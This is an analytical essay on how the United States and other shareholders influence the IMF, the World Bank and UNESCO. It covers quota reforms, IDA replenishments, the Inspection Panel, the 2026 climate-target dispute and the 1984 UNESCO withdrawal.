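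Congress approved the money in October with conditions. Before the United States paid, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had to confirm that the seven largest rich economies had publicly agreed to seek changes in the Fund's lending. Under these changes, borrowers would have to open up to trade, stop directing bank credit to favoured industries and treat foreign creditors fairly in bankruptcy. Loans in a sudden financial crisis would carry interest at least three percentage points above the normal rate and be repaid within two and a half years.

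The seven governments gave their assurance that they would try to change the Fund, without having to show that it had changed, and the increase took effect in January 1999. The board had already created a crisis-loan facility in December 1997, ten months before Congress asked for one with much the same interest rate and repayment period, so there was little left to do on crisis loans. The law probably made that existing policy harder to reverse.

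The same law set up a commission of eleven outside experts, led by the economist Allan Meltzer, to review the international financial institutions. It reported in March 2000 and split 8–3. The majority wanted the Fund to stop long-term lending to poor countries and give up detailed policy conditions. The Fund would instead make short, expensive loans to solvent emerging economies that had qualified in advance, for example by having well-capitalized banks. Critics replied that most countries in trouble would not qualify, and that the Fund would then have to abandon them or break its own rules.

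The Clinton Treasury rejected most of the commission's proposals, although it also favoured a narrower Fund. Later in 2000 the board moved modestly in the commission's direction by adding surcharges to large loans and encouraging earlier repayment. The Fund had opened a credit line in 1999 for countries that qualified in advance, as the commission favoured, but no country used it and the board let it lapse in 2003. The Fund introduced a more generous version in 2009, and Mexico signed up within weeks. The global financial crisis was a stronger reason for that change than the commission's nine-year-old report. The Fund also continued lending to poor countries as before.

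### Five years of waiting for the 2010 reform

In December 2010 the governors agreed to double quotas and to shift some voting power to large emerging economies, especially China. The United States gave up very little. A table in IMF (2010) shows the American share of votes falling from 16.727 to 16.479 percent, well above the 15 percent needed for a veto. Most of the new American quota would come from money the United States had already pledged to the Fund as a loan.

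Congress nevertheless took until December 2015 to approve the reform. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes the delay to a five-year struggle between Congress and the executive branch. The other members could not bring the reform into force without the United States. In April 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service, a majority of members had accepted it and only American approval was missing. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that by 21 January 2016, 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the accompanying change to the Executive Board, which entered into force five days later.

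For five years, Congress blocked a change that the American government had negotiated. The Fund kept lending by relying more on borrowed money, so the delay put limited pressure on its staff. The delay most hurt China, Brazil, India and other countries waiting for votes they had been promised. China went ahead with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in those years. It had other reasons for wanting its own bank, but the delay gave it a convenient argument for one.

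The executive branch has also used the veto. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) reports that David Malpass, a Treasury official, said in December 2018 that the United States opposed an increase under the fifteenth review. That review ended without one.

### The sixteenth review

The IMF (2023) announced that in December 2023 governors with 92.86 percent of the votes had approved a 50 percent increase in members' quotas, worth about $320 billion. The American governor must have voted for it, because the other members together have only about 83.5 percent of the votes.

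The increase then needed the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members had consented, including China, Russia and Iran, but they held only 72.78 percent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented. Even if every other member did, the total would reach only about 82.6 percent.

Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters that the increase would need no budget outlay, since it would largely move American money from an existing credit line for crises into the quota, so cost does not explain the delay. Every member's quota would rise by the same proportion, so the United States would keep its veto. Congress still left the measure out of the spending bill it passed in March 2026, and the administration asked again for the following year. The Fund's board extended the deadline for consent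 to 15 November 2026. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in mid-October Bessent was still working to secure approval while pressing the Fund to return to its core work.

Members of Congress have meanwhile been stating their conditions for approving the American capital increase. In June 2026 French Hill, a Republican from Arkansas, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill that would authorize the increase of SDR 41.5 billion, or about $56 billion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) sets out the accompanying terms.

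- The Treasury could not support a new issue of SDRs without Congress if the American portion came to more than half the American quota over eight years. The present limit is the whole quota. In 2021 the Fund issued SDRs worth $650 billion, and the American portion fell just below that limit.
- The United States would oppose giving China's currency more weight in the basket that determines the SDR's value, unless the Treasury reported that China was meeting a list of standards on exchange rates and debt relief.
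- The United States would oppose letting governments that support terrorism exchange their SDRs.
- The American director would urge the Fund to say where China's economic data fall short of its obligations.

A separate bill, the *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026*, would make the Treasury oppose a larger quota for any of the Fund's ten biggest shareholders that failed tests of exchange-rate transparency (congress.wiki, 2026). The President could waive the requirement.

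Most of these terms are instructions to American officials, so Congress could impose them without any other member's agreement, but they don't commit the Fund to anything. Congress's bargaining position is also not especially strong, because the IMF says it has enough resources for now. By October 2025, creditors had extended 86 percent of its bilateral credit lines to cover the wait.

As in the years after 2010, the delay mainly affects countries that want more votes. The next review of quotas cannot finish until Congress approves this one, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026). Members have agreed to work on a new formula, which could give large emerging economies more weight, but they cannot put it into effect until then.

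### Serving a shareholder or enforcing the rules

One of Congress's demands in the 2015 law concerned a rule that the Fund had set for itself and then relaxed. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, the Fund's board decided to make exceptionally large loans only when a country's debt was very likely to be sustainable. In May 2010 the staff could not say that Greece's debt met that standard. European governments feared that a Greek default would spread, so the Fund added an exemption for crises that threatened other countries, and it lent Greece €30 billion.

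The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in 2016 that the Fund had made this change without its usual deliberation, as part of approving the Greek loan. That comes close to drift, since management changed an important policy without presenting it clearly to the members. But the governments with the most votes wanted the loan, and an open debate probably would not have stopped it.

Congress required the Treasury to work for the exemption's repeal, and the board removed it on 20 January 2016, days before the quota increase took effect. The Fund was already moving that way, since its staff had suggested removing the exemption in 2014, but the timing makes it likely that the law hastened the decision. This is the best example in the Fund's recent history of a member using capital to restore a rule.

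The lending studies describe almost the reverse. When a Security Council member gets fewer loan conditions, or a government with powerful allies escapes a suspension, a shareholder has moved the Fund away from the standards it applies to everyone else. For the Treasury, this favoritism and the repeal are both successful uses of influence, but for a small member they are opposites, because only the repeal made the Fund more accountable to the membership as a whole.

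Restoring the lending rule took a published demand, a board vote and a text that anyone could check, whereas favours for an ally usually depend on private contact with staff and management, which leaves other members little to object to. Giving the largest contributor early access to the staff may therefore keep them responsive to that contributor while making it harder for everyone else to tell whether the staff are following the rules. The other members also cannot count on the largest contributor to object when the rules are bent. The US Treasury had supported the Greek loan in 2010, so in getting the rule restored Congress was overruling its own government as well as the Fund.

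## The World Bank: using replenishments and board votes to change policy

The World Bank has almost the same member governments as the IMF, and capital determines most of their votes there too. But donors to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, can bargain with the Bank every three years, because IDA cannot keep up its lending unless they replenish it. They have used these replenishments to ask for changes in how the whole Bank works.

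### Why IDA gives donors a lever

The Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), lends mostly to middle-income countries and raises the money by selling bonds. Members have paid in a small part of its capital and promised the rest if it runs into trouble, which lets it borrow cheaply. Income from its loans and investments covers its running costs. A member that dislikes the lending can vote against it but has no regular contribution to withhold. It can refuse money only when the IBRD asks for more capital, roughly once a decade.

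Once members have paid in new capital, the Bank can also fail to follow through on what it promised in return. As part of the 2018 capital increase, the Bank's private-sector arm promised to put 40 percent of its new commitments into the poorest and most fragile countries. Eight years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement* that progress had fallen "unacceptably short".

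IDA gives grants and charges little or no interest on its loans, so it depends much more on donors. Before each three-year period, donor representatives spend about a year negotiating how much to give and what IDA should do with the money. They record the Bank's policy commitments in a replenishment report, which its governors approve. When the next talks begin, donors can check whether the Bank kept those commitments before they pledge again.

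Contributions to IDA are voluntary, like earmarked grants, but the commitments cover the whole fund. Because the same staff run IDA and the IBRD under mostly the same rules, donors can ask for Bank-wide changes in return for IDA money.

In the replenishment that began in July 2025, donors pledged $23.7 billion to support about $100 billion in grants and loans, with most of the difference coming from repayments and bonds. Each donated dollar supports about four dollars of financing. The Biden administration had pledged $4 billion, and the Trump administration asked Congress for $3.2 billion. If financing fell in proportion, that $800 million cut would reduce grants and loans to poor countries by about $3.4 billion.

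The size of that loss makes withholding IDA money a powerful tool but an awkward one to use. A donor that does so to punish the Bank's management mainly hurts countries that had no part in the dispute.

### Campaigns, Congress and the Pelosi amendment

American environmental groups began campaigning against Bank projects in the early 1980s. Down To Earth's *Saving the World Bank* lists among their targets resettlement schemes that damaged Indonesian rainforest, failed dams in Kenya and roads that sped up deforestation in Brazil. The groups took their case to Congress, whose committees controlled the American contribution to IDA. Senator Robert Kasten, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for that money, took up their complaint about a road and settlement programme in the Brazilian Amazon, and in 1985 the Bank suspended payments for it. Two years later the Bank's president, Barber Conable,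 a former congressman, set up a central environment department.

The American vote on the Bank's board achieved less. In June 1986 the US director opposed a $500 million loan to Brazil's power sector on environmental grounds, but the other directors approved it.

In December 1989 Congress passed an amendment by Representative Nancy Pelosi. It barred American directors at the development banks from voting for any project likely to have significant environmental effects unless an assessment had been available to them and the public for at least 120 days. The rule took effect two years later.

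The United States had less than a fifth of the IBRD's votes, so the amendment could not block a loan. But it gave campaigners four months to study a project and lobby other governments before the board met. It also put pressure on management to publish assessments on time, because a late one made an American abstention likely and management preferred to avoid divided votes. The Bank introduced its own assessment rules in October 1989, while Congress was still considering the bill, and strengthened them in 1991. Congress probably hastened these changes, though staff in the new environment department wanted them too.

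In the IDA replenishment for 1990–93, donors also asked every country that borrowed from the fund to write a national environmental action plan.

### Narmada and the Morse Commission

In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada River and for the dam's canals. Richard Bissell, an early member of the Bank's Inspection Panel, estimated that the dam would displace well over 100,000 people. Bank policy had required a proper resettlement plan for such projects since 1980, but the Bank approved the loan without one.

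After years of protest in India and abroad, Conable commissioned an independent review in June 1991, the Bank's first of a project. Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme, led it with the Canadian jurist Thomas Berger, and they reported in June 1992. According to an internal World Bank memo, *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), Morse said the project had gone ahead without the data needed to judge its human and environmental effects, and that nobody had properly consulted the people affected. He also criticized the Bank's "incremental strategy" of accepting small improvements from India instead of enforcing the loan's terms.

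Management defended the project and sent the board its own paper on what to do next. On October 13 Morse and Berger complained about that paper in a letter to Conable's successor, Lewis Preston. They wrote that they had an interest in seeing that nobody misrepresented their findings (Sardar Sarovar Independent Review, 1992). *World Bank to continue aid* (Down To Earth, 1992) reported that they thought the board was receiving a misleading account.

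Later that month the board voted to continue the loan for the project, which an independent review had condemned, on condition that India met a series of targets by the following spring. Directors with about 42 percent of the votes, including those for the Bank's three largest shareholders, the United States, Japan and Germany, wanted to suspend the loan but were outvoted.

The dispute involved both drift and majority disagreement. Staff drifted when they broke the Bank's resettlement policy and gave the board an incomplete picture. But the directors themselves decided to continue the loan after they had the Morse report. Many of them represented borrowing countries that disliked foreign interference in a national project.

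India gave up the remaining money in March 1993, just before the deadline, when it was clear it would miss the targets. *Muddy waters*, a study of the conflict inside the Bank, describes this as the first time the Bank had ended a loan agreement over the environment or resettlement. The pressure ended the Bank's involvement, but India built the dam with its own money and inaugurated it in 2017, and the people in the valley still lost their homes.

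### The Inspection Panel

A second report in 1992 made it harder to treat Narmada as an isolated mistake. Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice-president, reviewed the Bank's loans and found that its own staff rated more than a third of recently completed projects unsatisfactory. He blamed an "approval culture" in which staff advanced their careers by getting new loans through the board and gained little from making the projects succeed.

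Down To Earth's *Wanted* reports that American campaigners were already asking for a permanent body to hear complaints from people harmed by Bank projects. IDA's next replenishment, agreed in December 1992, gave them a way to get it. Representative Barney Frank, who chaired the House subcommittee that had to authorize the American contribution, made clear in 1993 that approval depended on the Bank creating a complaints body and adopting a policy of publishing more documents. Congress then authorized two of the three years' payments and held back the third to see what the Bank did. Some development groups opposed using IDA money as leverage because poor countries would bear the loss.

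The idea also had support within the board, from both lenders and borrowers. Early in 1993 the directors from Germany, the Netherlands, Malaysia and Chile made their own proposal for an inspection unit. The board set up the Inspection Panel on September 22, 1993. World Bank (2018), a history of the Panel, calls it the first independent accountability mechanism at an international financial institution.

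The Panel has three members, who cannot take jobs at the Bank afterwards. People who believe a project has harmed them because staff broke the Bank's policies can complain to the Panel. If the board agrees to an investigation, the Panel reports its findings and management proposes a remedy. The Panel cannot stop a project or award compensation. The first complaint it received concerned Arun III, a planned dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from that project in 1995.

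In a 1984 article on Congress, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this kind of arrangement a "fire alarm", because overseers rely on outsiders to report problems instead of inspecting everything themselves. It suits a board of 25 directors that cannot follow thousands of projects. It addresses drift in particular, because the Panel compares what staff did with policies the members have adopted, but it does not help a government that dislikes the policies themselves.

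Congress kept monitoring the Bank after winning the concession. In June 1994, Frank's subcommittee held a hearing on the Panel and the publication policy (House Committee on Banking, Finance and Urban Affairs, *World Bank Disclosure Policy and Inspection Panel*, 1995). Congress had held back the third year's money, which gave the Bank a reason to keep its promises.

### Did the Bank's lending change?

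*Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) makes the strongest case that these reforms changed the Bank. It tries to explain why a secretariat drifts from what its members want and when they can bring it back. Orders to the Bank pass from voters to governments, the board, the president and finally the staff, and each link in this long chain can distort them. Shareholders also want different things, which lets management choose whom to satisfy. Nielson and Tierney argued that members can correct the staff when enough of them agree on what they want and write it into the institution's rules.

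They tested this against the Bank's reforms and its lending from 1980 to 2000. They found that the mix of loans shifted towards environmental projects after shareholders had agreed on reform, whereas it should have stayed much the same if staff had ignored the reforms. Early American pressure, without broad support on the board, had done less.

The timing fits their argument, but the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio also made environmental projects more popular with governments, and new international funds helped pay for them. Some borrowers might have asked for greener loans even without reforms at the Bank.

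In *World Bank Environmental Reform* (2005), Gutner welcomed the use of principal-agent theory but criticized the methods and data. One problem is that a count of environmental loans shows what the Bank financed, or what it called the projects, but not whether they helped the environment. Staff could meet a demand for greener lending by adding a conservation component to a conventional project or creating a new type of loan, and still supervise the work as poorly as before. In a companion article, *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, Gutner described the Bank's environmental performance as uneven despite many reforms.

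Gutner traced part of this gap to the members' own instructions. States sometimes give an organization complex tasks that are hard to build into its routines and may conflict with its other goals, which Gutner calls antinomic delegation. Members wanted the Bank to protect forests, for example, while it kept lending for roads and dams. The Bank is also both an agent of its members and a principal that depends on borrowing governments to carry out its projects, so even staff who follow the members' instructions cannot make a reluctant ministry enforce a conservation law.

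Nielson and Tierney defended their model and data in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing* (2005). The two sides were partly measuring different things. Lending patterns are reasonable evidence that shareholders changed what the Bank chose to finance, which is what a theory of control needs to explain, but they are poor evidence that the projects worked. A government that wants to know whether it has regained control needs both kinds of evidence, and evidence that projects worked is much harder to collect.

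### How staff can comply without changing much

The approval culture helps explain the gap. Suppose a loan officer has to attach an environmental assessment to every large project, but promotion still depends on how many loans the board approves. The officer will want an assessment that gets the project through. A consultant can write one after engineers have settled the design, when moving a road or lowering a dam would cause delay. The assessment then meets the requirement without changing the project. To change the officer's behaviour, managers would also have to reward staff for redesigning or dropping bad projects.

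Borrowers can respond in the same way. Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) examined the targets for environmental institutions in Bank projects and distinguished targets of form, which a government meets by passing a law or creating an agency, from targets of function, which it meets by getting the agency to do its job. The countries that most need reform are the least likely to meet the harder targets of function, so they choose the easier targets of form to keep receiving aid. The action plans that IDA donors requested around 1990 were vulnerable to this problem because a government could satisfy the donors by producing a document.

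The Inspection Panel gives staff a personal reason to follow the rules, because they don't want their projects investigated. But it can also encourage them to keep careful records or avoid risky projects, including some that poor countries need.

### The American demands of 2025

On April 23, 2025, Bessent demanded that the Bank and the IMF return to their original purposes. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) quotes a speech in which he complained of their "sprawling and unfocused agendas" and accused the IMF of mission creep into climate change, gender and social issues. He did not call for American withdrawal, which some conservatives had advocated (Euronews, 2025), but support would depend on the two bodies keeping to their missions.

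The Fund's members had authorized its climate work, so it was not the drift that "mission creep" suggests, and even a perfectly obedient staff would have continued it. In July 2021 the Fund's Executive Board endorsed a climate strategy that called for 95 posts from the Fund's own budget, and the board later agreed to pay for about 70. In 2022 it added a lending facility for long-term problems such as climate change.

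Citrin and Rollins (2026) found in *The IMF's Climate Change Work* that departments overspent their climate budget by $16.6 million, or almost 50 percent, in fiscal 2023. By fiscal 2025 the excess had fallen to 13 percent. Much of the excess came from countries' unexpectedly strong demand for the new loans. Climate took up 4.3 percent of the Fund's self-financed spending in 2025, a share too small to suggest that it had displaced the core work.

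The day after Bessent's speech, the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, promised to take the American concerns into account, saying that the Fund was a membership organization and would do what its members wanted (Zawya, *IMF will incorporate US concerns in its policies, Georgieva says*). She also said it had no climate experts as such, although it had hired 52 people for climate work since 2022, three-quarters of them as specialists. That autumn the Fund planned to merge its climate and gender units into a division for "macro-financial and structural policies" (do Rosario, *IMF to revamp key unit as U.S. objects to climate, gender stance*). In October Bessent welcomed the merger and the removal of "non-core issues" from the board's work programme (*Statement by Scott Bessent*, 2025).

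The Fund made these changes although most members still valued the work, as the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) found. The report warned that cuts were likely because some members supported the work less and management encouraged it less. It also found that changes in political support had affected staff incentives. An economist who sees a subject disappear from the work programme may well stop volunteering for it, even if the formal strategy remains in place.

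At the Bank, the results varied with how far other shareholders agreed.

| American demand | Result | Position of other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Finance nuclear power | The Bank lifted its ban in June 2025 | The board agreed |
| Finance more oil, gas and coal | The 2019 commitment not to fund oil and gas extraction still stood in July 2026 | Divided |
| Drop the target of 45 percent climate finance | The Bank dropped it in June 2026, but IDA keeps its own until 2028 | 19 of 25 directors had supported a target |
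| Let the climate action plan expire | The Bank extended it indefinitely | 12 directors, for over 100 countries, had asked for a one-year extension |
| Hold down administrative spending | Flat real budget | No clear division |

The Bank had financed only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959. Germany had long opposed nuclear lending, but its new government in 2025 was friendlier to it, and poor countries wanted more electricity. In June 2025 the directors agreed to allow nuclear lending but could not agree on gas extraction, and the restriction on gas remained. The United States was pressing for both changes, so American pressure alone cannot explain why only one succeeded.

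### The fight over the climate target

The Bank's 2021 climate plan set a 35 percent target for climate finance, and the Bank's president, Ajay Banga, raised it to 45 percent in late 2023. In October 2025, 19 of the 25 directors signed a letter supporting the Bank's climate work. The Straits Times' *World Bank to drop climate lending goal* (2026) reports that the directors for the United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia declined to sign, while those for India and Japan abstained.

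The American side still had an advantage because the plan was due to expire on June 30, 2026. The board usually decides by consensus, so opponents could let the plan lapse by refusing to agree to anything. In mid-June, an official from a developed country described the American position as "no, no, no and no" (Schonhardt, 2026, *US pushes World Bank climate target to the brink*). By then borrowers, this time including Russia and Saudi Arabia, had come out in favor of an extension.

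On June 29 the Bank gave up both targets and extended the rest of the plan. It promised to keep reporting its climate finance and to have its independent evaluators review the plan (World Bank, 2026). Gabbatiss (2026) reported in Carbon Brief that Britain's development minister called the result a compromise, since the Bank might otherwise have ended up with no plan at all.

The IDA replenishment protected more of the policy than the directors' letter did. IDA keeps its own 45 percent target until the current replenishment ends in mid-2028. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's Climate Change Action Plan extended despite US pressure* (2026) notes that the replenishment report also committed the whole Bank to developing a successor to the plan. Campaign groups cited that commitment in a letter to the directors in May. An indefinite extension of the old plan does not quite fulfil that commitment,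 but supporters had a written promise to defend, which was firmer than anything in Banga's announcement.

It is too early to tell whether dropping the target will change the Bank's lending. Brookings' *The significance of the World Bank's climate retreat* argues that targets help the Bank deliver its priorities. Joe Thwaites of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, hoped the United States' victory was mostly symbolic, because borrowers still want climate projects. In a poll that Gabbatiss cites, 79 percent of officials from developing countries wanted development banks to invest in solar power, and only 13 percent wanted gas plants.

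The latest figures don't settle the question. According to the World Bank's *2026 Climate Finance Update* (2026), climate finance made up 44 percent of the Bank Group's commitments in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, down from 48 percent the year before. But the Bank dropped the target only one day before that year ended, so staff may have been anticipating the decision, or the share may simply vary from year to year. Private money that the Group attracted to climate projects rose to a record $48 billion.

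These totals also have the weakness that Gutner saw in the older data. The Bank counts the part of each investment that helps reduce emissions or prepare for climate change, and critics have accused it of counting too generously. A target for the amount of climate finance rewards staff for finding climate benefits in projects they already planned. Bessent, who opposes the climate goal itself, similarly complains that the target leads staff to choose projects just to reach a number. The Bank says it will now focus on outcomes, such as net emissions and the number of people better protected against climate risks. That could be an improvement if it measures them well, but estimates of outcomes depend on forecasts and are harder for outsiders to check.

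### Why agreement among shareholders matters

American pressure was important in most of these episodes, and it often came first. Congress made the Inspection Panel a condition of IDA money, and the four directors' proposal might have failed without that pressure. But the United States lost when it lacked enough support on the board, as in the 1986 vote on Brazil and the 1992 vote on Narmada. It got the Panel when other lenders and some borrowers also wanted more scrutiny. The Panel has lasted more than thirty years under American governments with very different views of the environment.

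Once members agree, staff lose the freedom they had while members were divided. Borrowers' agreement matters even more at the Bank than at most international bodies, because the Bank cannot make a loan that no government wants. Donors can insist on an environmental assessment, but they need the borrower to act on it.

The climate target is the main counterexample, because a small group of shareholders got rid of it even though most directors supported it. They could do so because the board works by consensus and the plan had an expiry date. They could not end the plan or change IDA's target in the middle of a replenishment. Washington's next regular chance to bargain over that target will come in the talks for the period starting in July 2028. Other donors supplied about five-sixths of the money last time, so they will have leverage too.

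## Leaving UNESCO: the American and British withdrawals of 1984 and 1985

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of 1984, and Britain followed a year later. Each gave about a year's notice and offered to reconsider if UNESCO reformed in the meantime. The United States was the largest contributor, owing 25 percent of members' dues, or about $43 million a year, toward a regular budget of $374.4 million for 1984–85.

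### What UNESCO did, and for whom

UNESCO ran literacy campaigns, helped save ancient monuments, trained teachers and organized research on oceans and fresh water. In 1946 it had 28 members, 11 of them from Western Europe and North America. By 1984 it had 161, including 28 in the Western group and 62 African or Arab states, according to GAO's *Improvements Needed In UNESCO's Management, Personnel, Financial, And Budgeting Practices* (1984). Each member had one vote in the General Conference, the governing body that met every two years, and a two-thirds majority could adopt the budget.

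The first serious clash with Washington came in 1974, when members voted to exclude Israel from a regional group. Congress suspended American payments, and UNESCO borrowed from oil-exporting countries to fill the gap. Members readmitted Israel in 1976, and the United States resumed payments the next year. Congress had objected to a single decision that members could reverse with another vote.

By 1983 the complaints were much broader. That December, Gregory Newell, the Assistant Secretary of State for international organizations, wrote a memo recommending withdrawal on the grounds that UNESCO politicized almost every subject, was hostile to a free press and free markets, and had the least restrained budget in the UN system. *IPC Meeting on UNESCO* (Hill, 1984), a declassified set of State Department papers, contains the memo and a rebuttal by officers of the US National Commission for UNESCO,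 an advisory body that Congress created in 1946.

### The new information order

The New World Information and Communication Order alarmed American newspapers more than any other proposal. A few Western agencies supplied much of the world's international news, and developing countries wanted help building their own media. At the 1980 General Conference in Belgrade, a majority of members called for a new order to correct the imbalance. According to *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO* (Tifft, 1984), its goals included licensing journalists, an international code of press ethics and more government control over content. UNESCO backed off under Western pressure, but still set aside $16 million for a two-year programme to study media reforms.

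UNESCO never adopted licensing or censorship. In February 1983 the State Department itself told Congress that UNESCO had debated policies against a free press but not carried any out. At that autumn's General Conference the most restrictive drafts, from the Soviet Union and East Germany, never reached the floor. Delegates instead approved studies of government censorship and of the press as a "watchdog", both of which Western governments wanted.

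Newell saw these concessions as tactical retreats and expected the campaign to return, which was a reasonable fear because many members still supported the idea. But UNESCO had so far done little to restrict press freedom, so on that issue the United States was leaving over what UNESCO might do later.

### Politicized programmes and a growing budget

American officials also objected to UNESCO's disarmament studies, its help for the Palestine Liberation Organization and southern African liberation movements, and its interest in the "rights of peoples", which they feared governments would set above the rights of individuals. Staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee counted about $2 million of such politicized programmes in an annual programme of $186 million, or roughly 1 percent. The United States already deducted its share of the money for the Palestinians from its dues. Cutting the disputed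 items would therefore have saved it very little, though it could still object to them on principle.

The two sides disagreed about whether UNESCO's budget was growing quickly. Tifft reported that its two-year budgets had more than doubled in ten years, from $165.1 million to $374.4 million. UNESCO's director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, told Secretary of State George Shultz that the new budget was $56 million smaller than the last. M'Bow's reply appears in Spanish translation alongside the American notice letter from Shultz (1983), in *Retiro de Estados Unidos de la UNESCO*.

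Exchange rates probably explain much of the difference. UNESCO set its budget in dollars but spent a large part of it in French francs, and the dollar had risen. After adjusting for prices and currencies, UNESCO put the budget's growth at 2.5 percent, while Newell put it at between 3.8 and 5.5 percent. GAO found that UNESCO had applied its own budgeting methods inconsistently and had not clearly shown how the new budget differed from the old one. Member states therefore struggled to tell how much they had agreed to add to the budget.

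The General Conference made some effort to meet American concerns. M'Bow wrote that more than two-thirds of members, enough to pass a budget, had been ready to support a larger one. They accepted a Nordic compromise that cut it by $10 million, but the United States still voted no.

### M'Bow's secretariat and the 1984 audit

M'Bow, who came from Senegal, had led UNESCO since 1974 and won a second term in 1980. Critics accused him of running the agency through patronage. Tifft reported, for example, that the personnel director was a cousin of M'Bow's wife.

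After the United States gave notice, two congressional committees asked GAO to examine UNESCO's management. Its auditors worked in Paris from April to July 1984, interviewed more than 100 staff and published their report on 30 November. They found that M'Bow made most of the important decisions and many routine ones. He personally approved every contract extension, between 480 and 600 a year, as well as promotions and senior appointments. The post of deputy had been vacant for nearly three years, and staff told GAO that decisions often had to wait while M'Bow was travelling. M'Bow said that many staff avoided making decisions. Some officials agreed, while others said staff held back because they thought he wanted to decide everything.

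The auditors also found that the governing bodies had let this happen. The Executive Board, then of 51 member states, met twice a year to supervise the secretariat between General Conferences. It had encouraged UNESCO to set up a central evaluation unit in 1977, but seven years later the agency still had no effective way to tell which programmes worked. The Board paid for a study of how to make the budget clearer but did not act on it. UNESCO's external auditors had asked for the same improvement to its computer records three years in a row, and the Board had not pressed the secretariat to make it.

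Some of the spending came close to drift. UNESCO left many posts vacant in 1981–83 and spent about $17 million less on staff than it had budgeted. Most of that money went to temporary workers and the General Conference, but the secretariat put $1.8 million towards overruns and activities, some of them outside the original budget. M'Bow also controlled a special account for poorer countries, which paid out more than half its money in cash with little accounting for its use. One payment of $17,800 went to a member of the Executive Board, apparently against the Board's own rules. M'Bow first refused it, then approved it after the Board's secretary reported that the chairman was in favour.

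The secretariat's review that summer found duplicated activities in 57 of its 186 subprogrammes, at an estimated cost of $11.5 million. M'Bow sent four other internal reviews to the Executive Board but withheld this one as an internal matter, although the Board needed to know about such duplication.

GAO did not consider whether the United States should leave UNESCO. It thought UNESCO's financial controls were generally reasonable, and external auditors had certified the organization's accounts. GAO's own auditors could not see personnel files, so they could not fully check how M'Bow chose staff. Their evidence of centralized decisions and weak oversight is still convincing, particularly because a committee of the Executive Board independently found many of the same faults.

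### Drift, and a majority that disagreed

The audit shows that the secretariat had too much freedom, but member states had voted for the programmes Washington disliked most. An obedient staff under a different director-general could have fixed the budget tables, filled the vacant posts and evaluated the programmes, but it would still have had to study disarmament and communication. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, described the underlying problem when she complained that "the countries which have the votes don't pay the bill".

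M'Bow wrote to Shultz that member states decided UNESCO's priorities, so it was up to them to answer the charge that it had abandoned its principles. He added that they had taken most decisions since 1976 by consensus. The United States had joined the consensus on UNESCO's plan for 1984–89.

Consensus is weaker evidence of support than M'Bow implied, because members who disagree can still let a decision pass. The secretariat also influenced the majority by drafting many of its resolutions. Newell accused M'Bow of using grants and jobs to reward friendly governments, and the loose controls on M'Bow's special account make the accusation plausible. But patronage can hardly have created the demand for a new information order or the hostility to apartheid, since the same governments took similar positions in the UN General Assembly.

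The American diagnosis was about half right. UNESCO's management problems were serious, and the threat to leave could help with them, but the United States' quarrel over the disputed programmes was with the other members.

### The American year of notice

UNESCO's constitution originally had no exit clause. Members added one in 1954, after Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had announced that they were leaving. Under the clause, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the member gives notice. Shultz signed the American letter on 28 December 1983, so membership would end on 31 December 1984. If the United States had given notice four days later, it would have remained a member until the end of 1985.

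The timing mattered because no General Conference was due in 1984. The Executive Board could recommend reforms and prepare the next budget, but only the Conference could adopt that budget or change the constitution. The National Commission pointed out that the United States could extend its notice to the end of 1985 and wait for the Conference, but the United States did not extend it.

In his letter, Shultz complained of trends in UNESCO's policy, budget and management but didn't list any changes that would keep the United States in. President Reagan had told Shultz through the national security adviser to keep working for reform, and was prepared to review the decision if "concrete changes" followed. But the day after the notice, Newell told reporters there was "no conceivable way" that UNESCO could change enough, though he added that the government might look again if it did make significant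 progress.

Newell did not send M'Bow detailed proposals until 13 July 1984. By then Washington wanted a zero-growth budget, less politicized programmes, better management, and more protection for the Western minority when members adopted budgets and major programmes. The Executive Board could act on the first three demands, but the last would have required the majority to accept a limit on its own power. Congress demanded a similar limit at the UN the following year.

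The notice made UNESCO take reform seriously. In May the Board set up a temporary committee of 13 members, including Britain, to propose improvements. M'Bow convened five working groups of staff and outside experts, and in September gave up the power to appoint professional staff below senior level. In October the Board adopted by consensus its committee's recommendations on recruitment, evaluation, the presentation of the budget and closer supervision of the secretariat.

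*UNESCO Pullout* (Kroeger, 1984) reports that the Board also agreed not to increase the next budget, apart from a proviso for an extra $8 million. The United States objected to the proviso, but it was probably not decisive, since $8 million was only about 2 percent of the existing budget. A State Department official gave Kroeger a stronger reason, that the Board had made no concrete recommendation to change the programmes. GAO thought the reforms could improve management but said it was too early to tell whether UNESCO would carry them out.

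At the White House's request, the State Department had appointed a panel of academics, journalists and business people to monitor UNESCO during the year. In December, *UNESCO: Time to Leave* (Lasater, 1984), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that the panel had unanimously found no significant reform. Officials from several departments and the CIA also reviewed the evidence. On 19 December Newell announced that the United States would leave.

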